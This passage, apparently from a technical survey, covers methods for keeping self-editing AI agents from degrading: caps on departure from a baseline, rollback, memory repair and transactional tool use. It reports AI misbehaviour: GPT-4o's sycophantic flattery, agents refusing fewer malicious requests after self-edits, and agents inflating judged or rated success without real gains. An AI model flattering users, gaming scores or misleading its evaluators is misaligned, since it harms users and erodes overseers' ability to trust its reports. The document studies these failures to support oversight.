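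Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks where the score differed from the real goal. In one, a simulated car had to reach a finish line but earned points for being further to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forward but earned points for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the score, and the quantilizers did better on the real goal.

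However, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating the human demonstrations on the car and pinball tasks. They did substantially better only on the robot task, and only with q = 0.01. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions, but the theorem assumes that the quantilizer knows the baseline's probabilities exactly. Carey's agents had to learn from recorded games, and the top tenth of the 380 pinball games contained only 38 examples.

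### Conformal policy control

A quantilizer's owner has to choose q without knowing how much harm the selection will cause. When the developer can measure the harm, data from the trusted policy can set the limit. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy, whose expected loss is already within a limit the user chooses, and an optimised policy that may not be safe. The method works as follows:

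1. Run the safe policy and record the loss in each case.
2. For a given cap β, define a new policy that takes each action with probability proportional to min(π_optimised, β × π_safe).
3. Reweight the recorded cases to estimate this policy's expected loss. Add one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and a high weight, as an allowance for the next, unknown case.
4. Start with a very low cap, which copies the safe policy, and raise it step by step. Stop before the estimated loss exceeds the limit.

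Suppose the old support agent gives refunds in 5% of cases and replacements in 95%, while an optimised version gives refunds in 60%. One in five refunds breaks the shop's terms, compared with one in 100 replacements.

| Cap β | Refunds | Cases that break the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 or less | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 11% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 27% | 6.2% |
| 12 or more | 60% | 12.4% |

With a 5% limit on broken terms, a cap of 2 looks acceptable because the estimate is 4.8%. But if the log has only 1,000 cases, adding the imaginary case raises the estimate to 5.2%, so the cap has to be lower. With 5,000 cases, the estimate rises only to 4.9%, and a cap of 2 is still within the limit.

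At that cap, refunds become four times as likely as before. The method first limits refunds to 10%, twice their old share, and keeps the optimised version's 40% for replacements. It then doubles both figures so that they add up to 100%, which raises refunds to 20%. Unlike in the simple argument above, the cap therefore doesn't directly limit the growth in harm. That limit comes from step 3, which uses the final probabilities.

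To enforce the cap, the agent uses rejection sampling. It drafts an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β × π_safe / π_optimised). If it rejects the draft, it tries again. In the example, it accepts every replacement and one refund in six, so it needs two drafts per case on average. The optimised model needs no retraining, and the shop can change the limit later.

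Simply estimating the risk of many policies and choosing the boldest one that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data happened to understate. Prinster and colleagues instead prove a bound for the policy that their search selects:

expected loss ≤ limit + max(limit, B − limit) × s

B is the largest possible loss, and s measures the relative change in the chosen cap if one recorded case were different. If s is 1% and B is 1, a 5% limit becomes a bound of about 6%. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

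**Medical answers.** This test used the same kind of calibration to set a confidence threshold rather than to cap a policy. The data were GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions. A filter removed claims the model had little confidence in, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. For limits from 0.5% to 10%, the average loss over 25 random splits of the data stayed at or below the limit. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as the two methods it was compared with.

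In a second experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, on a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. It tended to choose unusual records, which were more likely to break an artificial constraint. Conformal policy control kept violations at the 20% limit while the program's prediction errors fell. On some data sets, the errors were smaller than without the limit.

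The third experiment trained a small language model (14 million parameters) to improve sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the simulation's rules. The method kept this share under control, and with limits above 60% the model found slightly better sequences than without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer trials. A limit of 60% is useful when a bad proposal only wastes a trial, but it would be far too high for wrong refunds.

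The guarantee covers the loss that the user chose and does not ensure a higher reward than the baseline's. In the refund example, the new agent may break the shop's terms more than twice as often as the old one and still meet its limit. A developer could allow a decline of about two percentage points by making task failure the loss and setting the limit at 42% for an agent that now fails 40% of tasks. Even then, the bound is an average over customers and over the data sets that the shop might have collected, so a particular log can lead to a cap that is too high. The 2015 method for logged data limits the probability of such an error.

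### Deferring to a mentor

A cap allows every action that the baseline sometimes takes, including dangerous ones. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can ask a mentor to act for it when it is unsure. The mentor could be a person or a policy known to be safe. For the shop, it could be a member of staff or the frozen copy of the agent.

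The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of the total probability, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case return across those models. At each step it also draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. If the mentor would do better in that world by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also lets the mentor act if every plan has a worst-case return of zero.

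Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually reaches at least the mentor's and that the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, although one earns twice as much, and the agent learns to choose the better action more often.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For each such event, the agent considers a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward afterwards. Until the event occurs, the agent's observations provide no evidence against this model. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the model in its set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe the event in advance. The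 agent avoids harmless new events for the same reason.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the model that predicts disaster starts with a probability of one in a billion, limiting the chance of failure to 5% means the agent can ignore at most 5 parts in 100 billion of its belief. Letting the mentor act alone at first could reduce the pessimism required, because the agent would be more confident about how the world works by the time it began to act.

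The proofs also require the true world and the mentor's true policy to be among the models that the agent considers. No computer could carry out the necessary calculations for realistic problems. The guarantee about returns holds only in the limit, so the agent could do worse than its mentor for any finite period. Cohen and Hutter explain that no algorithm can have a finite bound on regret in every environment, because some environments contain traps from which an agent can never recover. A developer can make an agent ask a person before it does something with no precedent in its log, but these theorems don't cover such a rule.

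### A factor of 117 over 50 steps

A language-model agent makes many decisions in one task, and their likelihood ratios multiply. If each of 50 steps can become 1.1 times as likely, a whole run can become 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. A harm that occurred once in 100,000 runs could then occur about once in 850. Over 100 steps, the factor is nearly 13,800, and the harm could occur in about 14% of runs. Keeping the factor to 2 over 50 steps would mean limiting the increase in each step's likelihood to about 1.4%.

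These are worst cases, and real changes usually partly cancel out. But some harms result from many conversations combined. For example, giving every customer a generous refund could empty the shop's budget, even though a single refund does little damage. For such harms, the "action" is a week of conversations, so the ratios also multiply across customers.

Successive updates can have the same effect. If each of ten updates has a cap of 2 relative to the agent it replaces, the final agent can be up to 1,024 times as likely as the original to cause some harm. If every cap is instead set relative to the frozen original, the limit stays at 2.

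Limiting the size of a text edit does not limit how much behaviour changes, because deleting a single "not" can reverse an instruction. In the memory experiment by Shao and colleagues, adding learned strategies to a coding agent's prompt made the agent about 76 times as likely not to refuse a malicious request.

A new tool has no finite ratio because the baseline never used it, so a capped policy never uses the tool, however high the cap. According to Carey's restatement of Taylor's results, the possible loss has no limit if a strategy takes even one action that the baseline never takes. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the safe policy into the optimised one so that the two overlap, but this doesn't help when the safe policy lacks the action. Someone would first have to add the tool to the trusted agent and find out how safely the agent uses it.

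Like importance sampling, conformal policy control needs the probability of each action under both policies, which users of closed models often can't see. Choosing the best of several drafts needs only samples from the baseline. The shop could have the frozen agent write four drafts and let the adaptive part of the system change only the rule that picks one. However badly that rule changes, no harm from a single reply can become more than four times as likely. If the system chooses among four drafts for each of five replies in a conversation, the limit rises to 4⁵ = 1,024, so choosing only once per conversation would be safer.

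This arrangement protects against rare harms but not against ordinary failures. Suppose each draft has an independent 60% chance of solving the customer's problem. If the shop chose among four drafts with a perfect rule, it would solve about 97% of cases, but with the worst rule it would solve only 13%. The shop would still have to test each change to the rule before adopting it.

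## Detecting a bad change and undoing it

Tests and limits on behaviour stop many bad edits but not all, so the owner of an adaptive system also needs a way to undo the rest. This requires restoring the agent's configuration and, separately, reversing what the agent did while the bad edit was in place.

Suppose the support agent adopts a rule on Monday that customers who mention a delay get a refund, and the owner restores the previous harness on Friday. The agent then behaves as it did before, but the shop has already paid a week of refunds and sent emails promising more. OpenAI faced the same problem when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025, since restoring the old model could not take back answers people had already acted on.

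Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, sort an agent's state by who controls it. The agent's private files can be restored from a saved copy, and the program that coordinates several agents can log and revert its own task list. Changes to outside databases and services are harder to undo. The agent can withdraw a change that it has only staged there, but once the change is live, someone has to compensate with another action, such as cancelling a booking.

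### Saving what an undo will need

The simplest precaution is never to overwrite anything. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a memory system that keeps every revision unchanged and marks the active one with a movable tag. Each saved version of the support agent should include its prompt, memory and tools together, because an old prompt may call a tool that the agent has since renamed.

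The owner also needs a record of what each change influenced. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends logging where each retrieved memory came from, whether it is still valid, and which answers, tool calls and later memories it influenced. With such a log, the owner could look up the refunds that followed from the delay rule instead of rereading every conversation.

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) let a system adopt an edit only if it has a working undo. Suppose an edit raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The old value can't be recovered from the new one, so the system has to save the 30 beforehand. If there was no time limit before, the undo has to delete the setting instead. EvoUndo runs each edit and its undo in many simulated states of the harness and compares the result with the starting state. The undo has to work in at least 19 of 20 states in each of two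 sets hidden from the model that writes the undo.

In 600 test tasks, a language model wrote 478 edits that achieved their purpose, but 197 of them (41%) had no working undo. All 96 useful changes to simple settings had one, but only one of the 76 useful changes to middleware, an ordered chain of steps that process each request, did. At first the model had commands only for restoring settings, prompts, tools and routing. With these, it repaired none of the 197 failed undos after general feedback from the checker, and 38 after detailed feedback on what the undo had failed to restore and where. With additional commands for ordered lists, files and network connections, it repaired 180 using only general feedback, so EvoUndo could accept 461 of the 478 edits.

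Saving the old value of everything an edit touches, then restoring those values to undo it, is simpler than EvoUndo and did better in a direct comparison. Sah and colleagues made one edit, then a legitimate second change, and tried to undo only the first. When the two changes affected different parts of the harness, restoring saved values worked in all 300 tests and EvoUndo in 243. When both changed the same part, restoring saved values worked in 159 tests and EvoUndo in 131. EvoUndo never succeeded where the simpler method failed. It might still be useful for state that a program can't simply save and restore, but the experiment did not show this. A team whose harness is made of text and code could start with saved values.

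### 77 extra failures before the alarm

A saved version helps only after someone notices that something is wrong. Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks and a bad edit lowers this to 46%. The owner compares the edited agent with a frozen copy that serves similar customers, using a one-sided test with a 5% error rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The number of tasks each version has to handle is

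n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.46 × 0.54) / 0.04² ≈ 1,900

By then the edited agent has failed about 77 more tasks than the frozen copy would have. If the shop splits its 1,000 weekly conversations evenly between the two, the test takes almost four weeks. Rolling back at that point prevents further losses but doesn't undo the earlier ones. The test also has a one-in-five chance of missing the fall.

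| Success rate after the edit | Tasks per version | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71 | 14 |
| 40% | 303 | 30 |
| 46% | 1,900 | 77 |
| 49% | 30,900 | 309 |

Small declines do more total damage before the alarm than large ones, because halving the decline roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. At the shop's volume, a one-point decline would go undetected for more than a year.

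The share of customers sent to the frozen copy also affects how long detection takes. If the owner believes that most edits help and sends only 10% of customers there, detecting the four-point fall takes almost 11 weeks, by which time there have been about 390 extra failures. Comparing the edited agent with an old measurement of 50% would need only about half as many tasks per version, but a harder mix of customers could then be mistaken for a bad edit.

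The betting test from PACE also works in reverse, with bets on the frozen copy, so the owner doesn't have to wait for a fixed number of tasks. With bets of 8%, a four-point fall would typically bring the wealth to 20 after about 1,900 pairs of customers, and a larger fall would do so sooner.

An alarm shows that the current version is worse than the frozen copy, but not why. If the agent has adopted five edits during those four weeks, any of them could be responsible, or two could conflict. The owner must then either test the edits separately, while customers keep getting the worse version, or go back to a version from before all five.

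### Memories written from other memories

If the bad edit is a memory entry, deleting only that entry may not remove the rule it contains. The agent can write the same rule again from records it made while following it, as an earlier section described, and copies can survive in other forms. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test of a memory system in which a language model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Later memories can draw on earlier ones, so a summary might preserve the delay rule in different words. The paper also reports that one version of mem0, a widely used memory tool, copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

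*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) likewise points out that deleting a source record leaves any earlier summary of it unchanged, because the summary is a separate object.

The remedy has a precedent in truth maintenance, a technique from 1979 in which a program withdraws a belief when its justification fails. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, apply a similar idea to agents. Their method records which items the agent used to produce each summary, stored result or skill. When the owner deletes or corrects an item, the method takes these steps:

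1. Follow the links to everything that the agent derived from the item, directly or indirectly.
2. Take all of it out of use immediately.
3. Rebuild what the remaining evidence can support, starting with the items that others depend on.
4. Check each rebuilt item and return it to use only if it passes.

The checks matter because a language model may write a different summary each time. *MemShift* (2026) contrasts this with software build systems, where rebuilding from the same files gives the same result.

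Without this procedure, six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items available to the agent; with it, none remained available. This result follows from the design as long as the record of influences is complete, which it was in these experiments. Much of the withdrawn material stayed unavailable. After deletions, the method restored 22% of the items it tried to repair on a tool-use benchmark and 5% on a benchmark of long-running memory.

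Real agents rarely have a complete record, because nobody can see which parts of a prompt the model relied on. Mraz and colleagues suggest recording everything the agent observes as a safe approximation. For the support agent, any memory in view when it wrote a new note would then count as a source of that note. This should miss few affected notes, but it also withdraws many harmless ones. If the bad rule was a line in the main prompt, it was in view for every note written since its adoption, so the owner would have to withdraw them all. Selective cleaning would then remove as much memory as restoring the snapshot from before the edit.

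Users of commercial assistants have less information for tracing and undoing a bad change. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that people can view and delete the memories ChatGPT has saved, but that OpenAI's public documentation gives less detail on where derived memories came from and whether deleting a memory also removes all the memories derived from it.

### What an old snapshot throws away

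Restoring a complete snapshot avoids the search for derived memories, but it also discards everything good added since the snapshot. In the EvoUndo comparison, restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 tests because it erased the legitimate second change. A support agent restored to its state of four weeks ago would lose customers' new addresses and any useful lessons it had learned since then. The owner could keep facts about orders and customers in a separate database, so that restoring the agent's rules would not erase those facts.

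Undoing a change also erases what the agent learned from the mistake, so the agent may propose the same edit again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that go wrong partway through a task. The method restores an earlier state of the environment but keeps a separate memory of what the agent discovered, what it tried and why it failed. That memory leaves out claims about the current situation, since the rollback may have made them false. For example, an agent that had picked up a key before the rollback may remember where it found the key but should not assume it still has it. The method raised average success by up to 6.6 percentage points over other approaches.

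The shop could keep a similar list of withdrawn edits outside the harness, with the evidence against each. Yu and colleagues warn that too broad a lesson can rule out good alternatives. For example, "Never refund delayed orders" would rule out refunds that some customers are owed.

### Holding actions back until the task is complete

The second job, reversing effects on the world, is easier if the system prepares for it before acting. Databases do this with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them become final, at a moment called the commit, or none take effect. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies transactions to agents' tools. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix handles each action according to whether it can be delayed or reversed.

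| Type of action | Example | Before the commit | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can wait | Writing a local file | Atomix holds the change | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible | Reserving a hotel room | The agent reserves it at once | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Irreversible | Sending an email or a payment | Atomix holds it back | Atomix never sends it |

When the agent finishes its steps, Atomix closes the list of actions. It commits them only when no earlier unfinished work can affect the same bookings or files. The owner can add another condition for committing, such as requiring a logged return before a refund. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order. This compensates for the reservations but doesn't fully reverse them, because the hotel may keep a fee and other people may have seen the room as taken.

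Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 tasks that went wrong before an email should have gone out. Atomix sent none of these emails, and delivered all 500 in a matching set of valid tasks. A method that relied only on compensation sent 400 of the invalid emails, which could not be recalled. Two older methods also sent no invalid emails, but they needed separate code for the email tool.

The protection depends on the labels that developers give each tool. When the researchers labelled email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If a payment goes through and the email then keeps failing, Atomix can only report what happened.

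*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) coordinates several agents that change the same live system, where changes often can't be held in a buffer. It therefore prepares an inverse before each change. Every tool that makes changes has three parts: one saves what the inverse will need, one makes the change and one restores the earlier state. Before a database is deleted, for example, the first part copies its structure and contents, because nobody could reconstruct them afterwards. In one experiment, a tool-building agent created 12 tools for changing a computer cluster and found a working inverse for each.

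External mail and payments cannot be undone. CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order at the start and blocks each agent from taking these actions until every agent before it has committed. After that, no earlier agent can change the information on which a payment depends.

### When others have acted on the result

An agent can undo a step correctly and still leave things inconsistent. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that works out when three people are free and then sends them invitations. If the first step turns out to have used an outdated calendar, the assistant can rerun it. But the invitations have already gone out, and the meeting time in them may not be among the new free times.

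After a failure, DART identifies the part of the task that failed and looks through the restore points saved for it, starting with the latest. It rejects a restore point if rolling back to it would undo output that completed work elsewhere has used, or would go back past an effect the developer has marked as irreversible. If no restore point is left, DART reruns the whole task.

In an audit of 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and Yang and colleagues judged every decision correct. Because 35 is a small sample, the true rate of unsafe rollbacks among those DART allows could still be as high as about 8%. DART also saved work in one set of scheduling failures, where it repeated one action instead of the 29 needed to rerun the task.

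However, developers have to specify in advance which steps depend on which and where a rollback may stop. DART also responds only to visible failures, such as an error message or a timeout. It would not detect an outdated calendar, so something else would have to report the problem. Rerunning the whole task, which Yang and colleagues call always safe, could send a second set of invitations unless the email tool recognises duplicates.

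### Retrying after a lost confirmation

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents repeat actions in this way. In the main experiment, an outside service carried out an action, such as charging a customer, but the connection failed before the agent received confirmation, so the agent saw only an error. The researchers ran each task once normally and once with this fault, in 2,880 paired trials on 12 workflows with two small Llama models.

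The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Naive retry, which repeats the failed call up to three times, caused duplicate effects in 512 of its 960 trials, or 53%.

A version of EvoUndo did almost as badly as naive retry, recovering 43.9% of the time compared with 42.8%, and it produced duplicates in 52% of trials. The experiment let it keep a local log of its own calls, but gave it no prepared inverses and no way to ask the service whether an action had gone through. So after a lost confirmation it couldn't tell a completed charge from a failed one, and it usually tried again. The experiment shows that a local log is not enough in this situation, but it doesn't test EvoUndo's main purpose, which is undoing changes to the harness.

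The most effective remedy was to have services check idempotency keys, which are labels that stay the same when an agent repeats a request, so that the service can ignore the repeat. Adding keys reduced duplicates only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services checked them. In a later experiment with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the researchers made all 12 services check the keys. Recovery rose from 33% to 97%, and duplicates disappeared. The choice of model mattered much less, since naive retry with these two models still caused duplicates in 58% of trials.

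The commercial models also faced faults at other moments. The table gives the recovery rate on four workflows where all three kinds of fault could occur.

| Method | Before the action | Partway through | After the action, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys, where services check them | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Restricted EvoUndo | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the service, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

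Retrying an action is safe if it has not changed anything yet. If the action stopped halfway, the agent has to find out what it left behind and be able to repair it. Checking before retrying helped in only one of the four workflows. In another, the agent could not continue because the interrupted action had left a lock file that the agent had no way to remove.

### Refunds that became final weeks ago

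Transactions protect against tasks that fail before they commit, but a bad self-edit usually becomes apparent much later. Each refund under the delay rule is a single, properly confirmed payment, so Atomix would release it and an idempotency key would not block it. CoAgent deletes the information it needs to reverse an agent's actions once the agent commits. By the time a four-week comparison reveals the problem, the shop can only compensate, for example by asking customers to return the money.

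The shop could let small refunds through, send large or unusual ones to staff, and limit the total. This is more practical than holding every refund until the comparison is over, which would make customers who are owed money wait a month. If the edited agent may issue at most 20 more refunds a week than the frozen copy does for the same number of customers, a bad rule can cause at most 80 extra refunds in four weeks, even if the test misses the problem. But the owner has to know in advance that refunds are the risk, and an edit that correctly gives more customers their money back would reach the same limit.

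## What the guarantees require of feedback

A guarantee against getting worse covers only the quantity that someone measures, in the cases where they measure it. The table shows what feedback each family of methods needs.

| Method | Signal | Must baseline performance be known? | Fresh samples? | Must tasks stay stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from logs | Outcome of each logged case, often with action probabilities | Sometimes, to set a floor; the log can supply an estimate | Not for the first update | Yes, or follow a smooth trend |
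| Conservative bandits | Outcome of each choice, or users' preferences between pairs | Known, or estimated during the run | Yes, from live trials | Usually; some versions need only a steady default |
| Testing one edit | Results of both versions on the same tasks | No | Yes, for each candidate | Yes, from the test onwards |
| Long series of edits | The same, plus a count of all attempts | No | Yes, for each attempt | Yes, or the guaranteed gain shrinks |
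| Capping departure from the baseline | Samples or action probabilities from the baseline | Its rate of harm must be low | No | Yes |
| Rollback after comparison with a frozen copy | Outcomes for both versions | No, the copy supplies it | Yes, continuously | No, if both serve similar customers |
| Approval under drift | Correct outcomes for a sample from each period | No, but the cost of abstaining must be | Yes, every period | Only roughly; changes must be limited |

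A cap needs the least feedback, but it protects only against rare harms. Running a frozen copy removes the need for stable tasks, but it can't correct a misleading score, because the owner judges both versions by the same score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

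The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the model generally scored well on OpenAI's own evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

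The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A stricter statistical test would probably not have stopped this update. If users preferred the new answers, a larger trial would only have given stronger evidence of that preference. The same weakness in feedback let the coding agents described earlier score higher while refusing fewer malicious requests. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. This policy gives more weight to expert judgement, which has no known error rate.

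Ratings can also be uninformative when no model has been trained on them. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 simulated customer-service conversations in retail and air travel. The agent failed to do what the customer needed in 57.5% of the conversations rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of all 150, so a good rating gave no information about success. When the researchers weakened one agent, its success rate fell from 66% to 5%, while satisfaction hardly changed. However, these raters only read transcripts, whereas a real customer would eventually notice that a refund had not arrived.

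### How far a proxy can be trusted

A proxy score can still support a guarantee if it tracks the true goal closely enough and the new policy stays close enough to the old one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make this precise. They require a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the baseline. They prove that

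[J(new) − J(baseline)] / σ_J ≥ (1/r) × { [P(new) − P(baseline)] / σ_P − √[(1 − r²) × χ²] }

J is the true return and P is the average proxy score. The two σ terms are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the baseline. χ² measures the distance between the policies. It is calculated by dividing each situation-action pair's frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the baseline, averaging this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracting 1.

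Suppose the shop's support agent solves 60% of its tasks and gets a thumbs-up in 50% of its conversations, and the correlation between solving the task and getting a thumbs-up is 0.8. An edit makes half of the agent's usual conversations 25% more likely and the other half 25% less likely, which raises the thumbs-up rate to 60%.

1. The proxy gain is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 standard deviations.
2. The distance χ² is ½ × 1.25² + ½ × 0.75² − 1 = 0.0625, so the penalty is √(0.36 × 0.0625) = 0.15.
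3. The guaranteed true gain is (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.8 = 0.0625 standard deviations. One standard deviation of success is 0.49, so this is about three percentage points.

The next table keeps the same ten-point rise in ratings but changes the other two quantities.

| Correlation r | Change in how likely conversations are | Guaranteed change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±25% | +3.1 points |
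| 0.5 | ±25% | −1.6 points |
| 0.8 | ±50% | −6.1 points |

In the last two rows, the edit may well help, but the theorem doesn't rule out a loss. The condition is very hard to meet when the proxy is weak. With r = 0.5, an edit has to achieve at least 87% of the largest proxy gain possible at that distance before the theorem guarantees any improvement. In the sample that Bodhwani and colleagues studied, satisfaction and success were slightly negatively correlated, so the theorem would not apply.

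The correlation has to come from the baseline's behaviour because optimising the proxy can destroy that correlation. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. A program trained only to raise the average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

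The distance also has to count both the situations a policy reaches and its choices in each one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no measure based on choices alone can give a similar guarantee. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the choices but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The baseline's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands, where higher is better), and optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599.0. A penalty on changed choices gave −74.8, and one that also counted the situations reached gave −47.6.

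The second kind of penalty improved on the baseline in all four simulations where the two kinds differ. But the reported results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer with only the proxy could not identify. To use the theorem, the shop would first have to find out the true outcomes of a sample of its frozen agent's conversations and estimate r from them.

### Judges that favour the new version

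Many developers have a language model judge whether an agent succeeded. Its random errors average out over many tasks, but its bias does not. Suppose the old support agent solves 60% of tasks and an edited version solves 58%. The judge accepts 90% of solved tasks from either version. It also wrongly accepts 20% of the old version's failures and 30% of the new version's, because the new version writes more convincing replies. The judged success rates are then

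- old: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 20% = 62.0%
- new: 0.58 × 90% + 0.42 × 30% = 64.8%

The judge reports a gain of 2.8 points when the truth is a loss of two.

| Tasks per version | Typical 95% interval for the judged gain |
|---|---|
| 100 | −11 to +16 points |
| 1,000 | −1.4 to +7.0 points |
| 10,000 | +1.5 to +4.1 points |
| 100,000 | +2.4 to +3.2 points |

With 100 tasks, a careful gate would probably reject the edit for lack of evidence. With 10,000, the same gate would confidently adopt it.

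Asking the judge several times about each conversation doesn't solve the problem either. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that a majority vote makes a judge more reliable only where it is already right more than half the time. If the judge recognises a certain kind of failure 40% of the time, a majority vote of three independent answers recognises it 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2%.

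Recent measurements suggest that judges do treat versions differently. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three judges the patches that 35 versions of a simple coding agent had written for 250 software problems. The judges could read the patches but not run them, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' own tests. For a typical version, the judges accepted 40% to 66% of the patches that failed these tests. On the same problems, this false-acceptance rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the more capable half of the versions than for the less capable half. The study doesn't show that greater capability causes the difference, and the tests contain some errors.

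Li then looked at 20 pairs of older and newer versions, which gave 60 decisions across the three judges. In eight of these, the judge's results showed a clear improvement that the tests did not establish. For one upgrade, the test-based success rate changed by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4, while two judges reported gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points, with intervals entirely above zero. In three other decisions, the judge's results did not show an improvement that the tests had detected. No judge's results clearly favored a version that was clearly worse.

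Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version is a common remedy that can make the comparison less accurate. In the support-agent example, the corrected score is (64.8 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 64%, which raises the apparent gain from 2.8 points to 4. The correction would work if the judge had the same error rates on both versions, but the rates differ, and the formula magnifies the difference. In Li's data, the correction increased the average error in a comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5.

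Judges separate very different agents more reliably than similar ones. Bodhwani and colleagues found that their main judge's ranking of 25 agent configurations correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by actual success. But when two agents' success rates were less than ten points apart, the judge preferred the worse one 31% of the time (95% interval 12% to 50%), compared with less than 1% of the time for wider gaps. Most self-edits make small differences, so most comparisons at an acceptance gate are the kind on which judges are least reliable.

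The length of a run can also affect the verdict. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An edit that makes an agent more thorough could therefore lower its judged score. Judges also err in different directions. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that on the hardest cases some rejected too many successes while others accepted too many failures.

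A judge can even notice a problem without affecting the decision. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 test conversations, its automatic gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. It could score only the agent's understanding of the request, tone and personalisation, so it filed nearly all its notes about faulty carts and order confirmations under tone. The gate ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. A correction formula cannot recover the true defect rate from a gate that always reports zero failures.

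The problem can be worse when an agent grades itself, because language models tend to prefer outputs like their own. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recommends grading the agent on records in outside systems and ignoring its account of what it did. For example, the shop could check whether a refund appears in its payment system. If a judge is unavoidable, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) advises using one to guide the edits and a different one for the final report.

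### Outcomes for only some customers

Customers who leave a rating are not a random sample. Suppose the support agent solves 600 of 1,000 tasks, and that 10% of the customers it helped leave a rating, compared with 30% of the others. The shop gets 60 good ratings and 120 bad ones, and would estimate a success rate of 33%. Now the agent starts asking customers for a rating whenever they say thank you, and the response rate among those it helped rises to 30%. The shop gets 180 good ratings and 120 bad ones, so its estimate rises to 60%, although the agent solves no more tasks than before.

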